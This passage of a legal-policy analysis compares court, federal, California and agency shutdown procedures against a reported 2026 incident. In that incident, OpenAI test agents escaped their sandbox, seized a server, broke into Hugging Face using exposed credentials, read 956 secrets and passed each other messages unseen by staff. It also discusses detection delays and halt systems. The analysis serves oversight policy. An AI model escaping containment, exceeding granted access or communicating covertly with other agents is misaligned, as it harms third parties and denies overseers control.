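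The government has the better reading for the Hugging Face break-in, but the developer's textual argument is strong enough that a court could rule for either side. The government's case is much weaker for the server that agents seized in June. The agents had left their sandbox, but they were still on OpenAI's own network and had harmed nobody else.

The developer's reading also leads to an odd result, because the Secretary might have had power over a minor trespass in May but not over the July break-in. On May 13, an agent in a training run used somebody else's Hugging Face credentials, which were already exposed online, to look for a file. Because the agent was being trained rather than tested, the exclusion would not apply.

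California's SB 53 is worded more carefully. Among other incidents, it requires companies to report a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." Congress could similarly exclude only the behavior a test is meant to produce, and only on systems whose owners have agreed to it. The exemption would then cover an attack on ExploitGym's assigned targets but not the attack on Hugging Face. If a model escapes but stays within the developer's own network, the law could require the developer to tell the government immediately without automatically giving officials the power to shut anything down. That would leave companies free to run risky tests while giving officials an early warning.

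### California's proposed order

California's shutdown power is still a recommendation. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing. Four lawmakers have drafted bills, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra wants "real shutdown authority" in the law.

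If the power had existed in July, the state would probably have learned about OpenAI's role from the July 21 announcement. Most incidents that companies must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report. The recommendations would expand incident reporting and require independent testing during training as well as before release, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). An outside tester working at OpenAI in early July might have heard about the seized server.

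Under the recommendation that the Governor of California summarized, the state could have ordered an immediate shutdown in an "emergency." It is unclear whether July 21 would have qualified, because the break-in was over and the test runs had stopped. It is also unclear when OpenAI would have been heard and when the order would have ended.

### An agency order that lapses

The last procedure is an agency order that expires unless the agency goes to court. Under the time limits suggested earlier, an agency that issued its order at noon on July 21 would have had to file in court by noon on July 24. OpenAI could have asked a judge to narrow the order, and the judge would have had to hear the request within 48 hours. The order would have lapsed on July 28, or on August 4 with the one extension allowed.

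This procedure would have been most useful much earlier, if the statute allowed orders after a failed containment test and required developers to report such a failure immediately. OpenAI would then have reported the seized server on July 5, and on July 6 the agency could have ordered the hacking tests to stay off while an independent engineer checked the repairs. Instead, OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet within about a day.

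The order might not have prevented the break-in. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, which an engineer with a week to look might also have missed. But the engineer might have noticed that agents in separate test runs were leaving each other messages, something the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not know at the time.

The table compares the procedures, assuming the government learned of OpenAI's role on July 21 and acted that day. The time limits come from the laws and proposals, and every other entry is an inference.

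| Procedure | Who could act, and when | Trigger met? | Possible order | Company first heard | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TRO | Hugging Face, July 20 | Doubtful, since the break-in was over | Preserve logs, isolate the research machines, list all copies | July 21, before the order | August 4, unless extended |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, July 21 | Only if the testing exclusion does not cover escapes | Stop using the models; power over training is unclear | By petition to the Secretary, due July 23 | None |
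| California's proposal | State government, July 21 | Unclear | Immediate shutdown | Open | Open |
| Agency order that lapses | Agency, July 21, or July 6 with immediate reporting | Yes, if a failed containment test is enough | Isolate the cluster, lock the weights, pause training | About July 23, if it asks at once | July 28, or August 4 if extended |

### The slowest step

Detection was by far the slowest step. Eleven and a half days passed between the agents' first contact with the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them, and the entire break-in at Hugging Face happened in that time. An emergency order could have prevented the break-in only if somebody had acted on the earlier warnings.

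An internal OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet as early as May, and on-call staff looked at the June 27 alert and let the run continue. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says the safeguards in its public products, which were not running during the test, would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. An official with less information than the on-call staff would probably have let the run continue too, so a faster legal procedure would have helped little without better monitoring.

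The July 19 alert arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, and staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. It took until July 29 to find the last checkpoint. The 35-second halt system that OpenAI has since described would shorten the first delay, but it cannot stop a copy that staff have forgotten is running.

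Judges would probably have acted faster than that, since they have issued TROs quickly in other cases. But the agents got from the first leaked data to Hugging Face's source code in about 44 hours, so somebody would have had to spot them on Saturday and reach a judge that weekend.

The legal problem was missing authority rather than slow procedure, since no federal statute clearly empowered an agency to halt a model for breaking into another company. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, and calls that use of the law awkward. An export law would fit even worse for a research model that only the company's own staff used. The lack of authority did little harm in July because OpenAI stopped voluntarily.

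### If OpenAI had fought the order

Suppose instead that OpenAI had insisted on July 21 that it had fixed the problem, and that the research model was midway through a training run on the hypothetical 100,000-chip cluster, where a pause would idle $6 million worth of computing a day.

An ordinary TRO would then work reasonably well for isolating the cluster, because Hugging Face's logs prove the break-in and OpenAI would have given no reliable assurance that it was over. A pause in training would need different evidence. The best argument for one is that, by OpenAI's own account, the agents had been trained during a period when they could reach the internet and leave each other messages without permission. More training in the same conditions might strengthen those habits. OpenAI would answer that it could repair the training environment and carry on. A judge might therefore pause the run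 until an independent engineer had checked the repairs, which could take a few days.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the penalty for violating an order is up to $20 million a day. But the Secretary can impose it only after notice and a hearing, and can also ask the Attorney General to sue in a district court. A developer that refused to obey might therefore get in front of a trial judge sooner than one that obeyed and petitioned the D.C. Circuit. This creates a bad incentive to disobey, even though the trial judge might decline to consider whether the order was valid. An agency order that lapses avoids this incentive, because the agency must go to court within three days to keep the order in force, even if the developer complies.

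In this version, deciding whether the model is still dangerous replaces detection as the slowest step. Hugging Face published its full technical timeline on July 27, eleven days after its first announcement. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, were still assessing the models' behavior at the end of July. A judge holding a hearing on July 28 would have had good evidence of what the agents had done but very little independent evidence of what they would do next. That evidence would be enough to keep the cluster isolated and the weights locked, but probably not to extend the training pause for another month.
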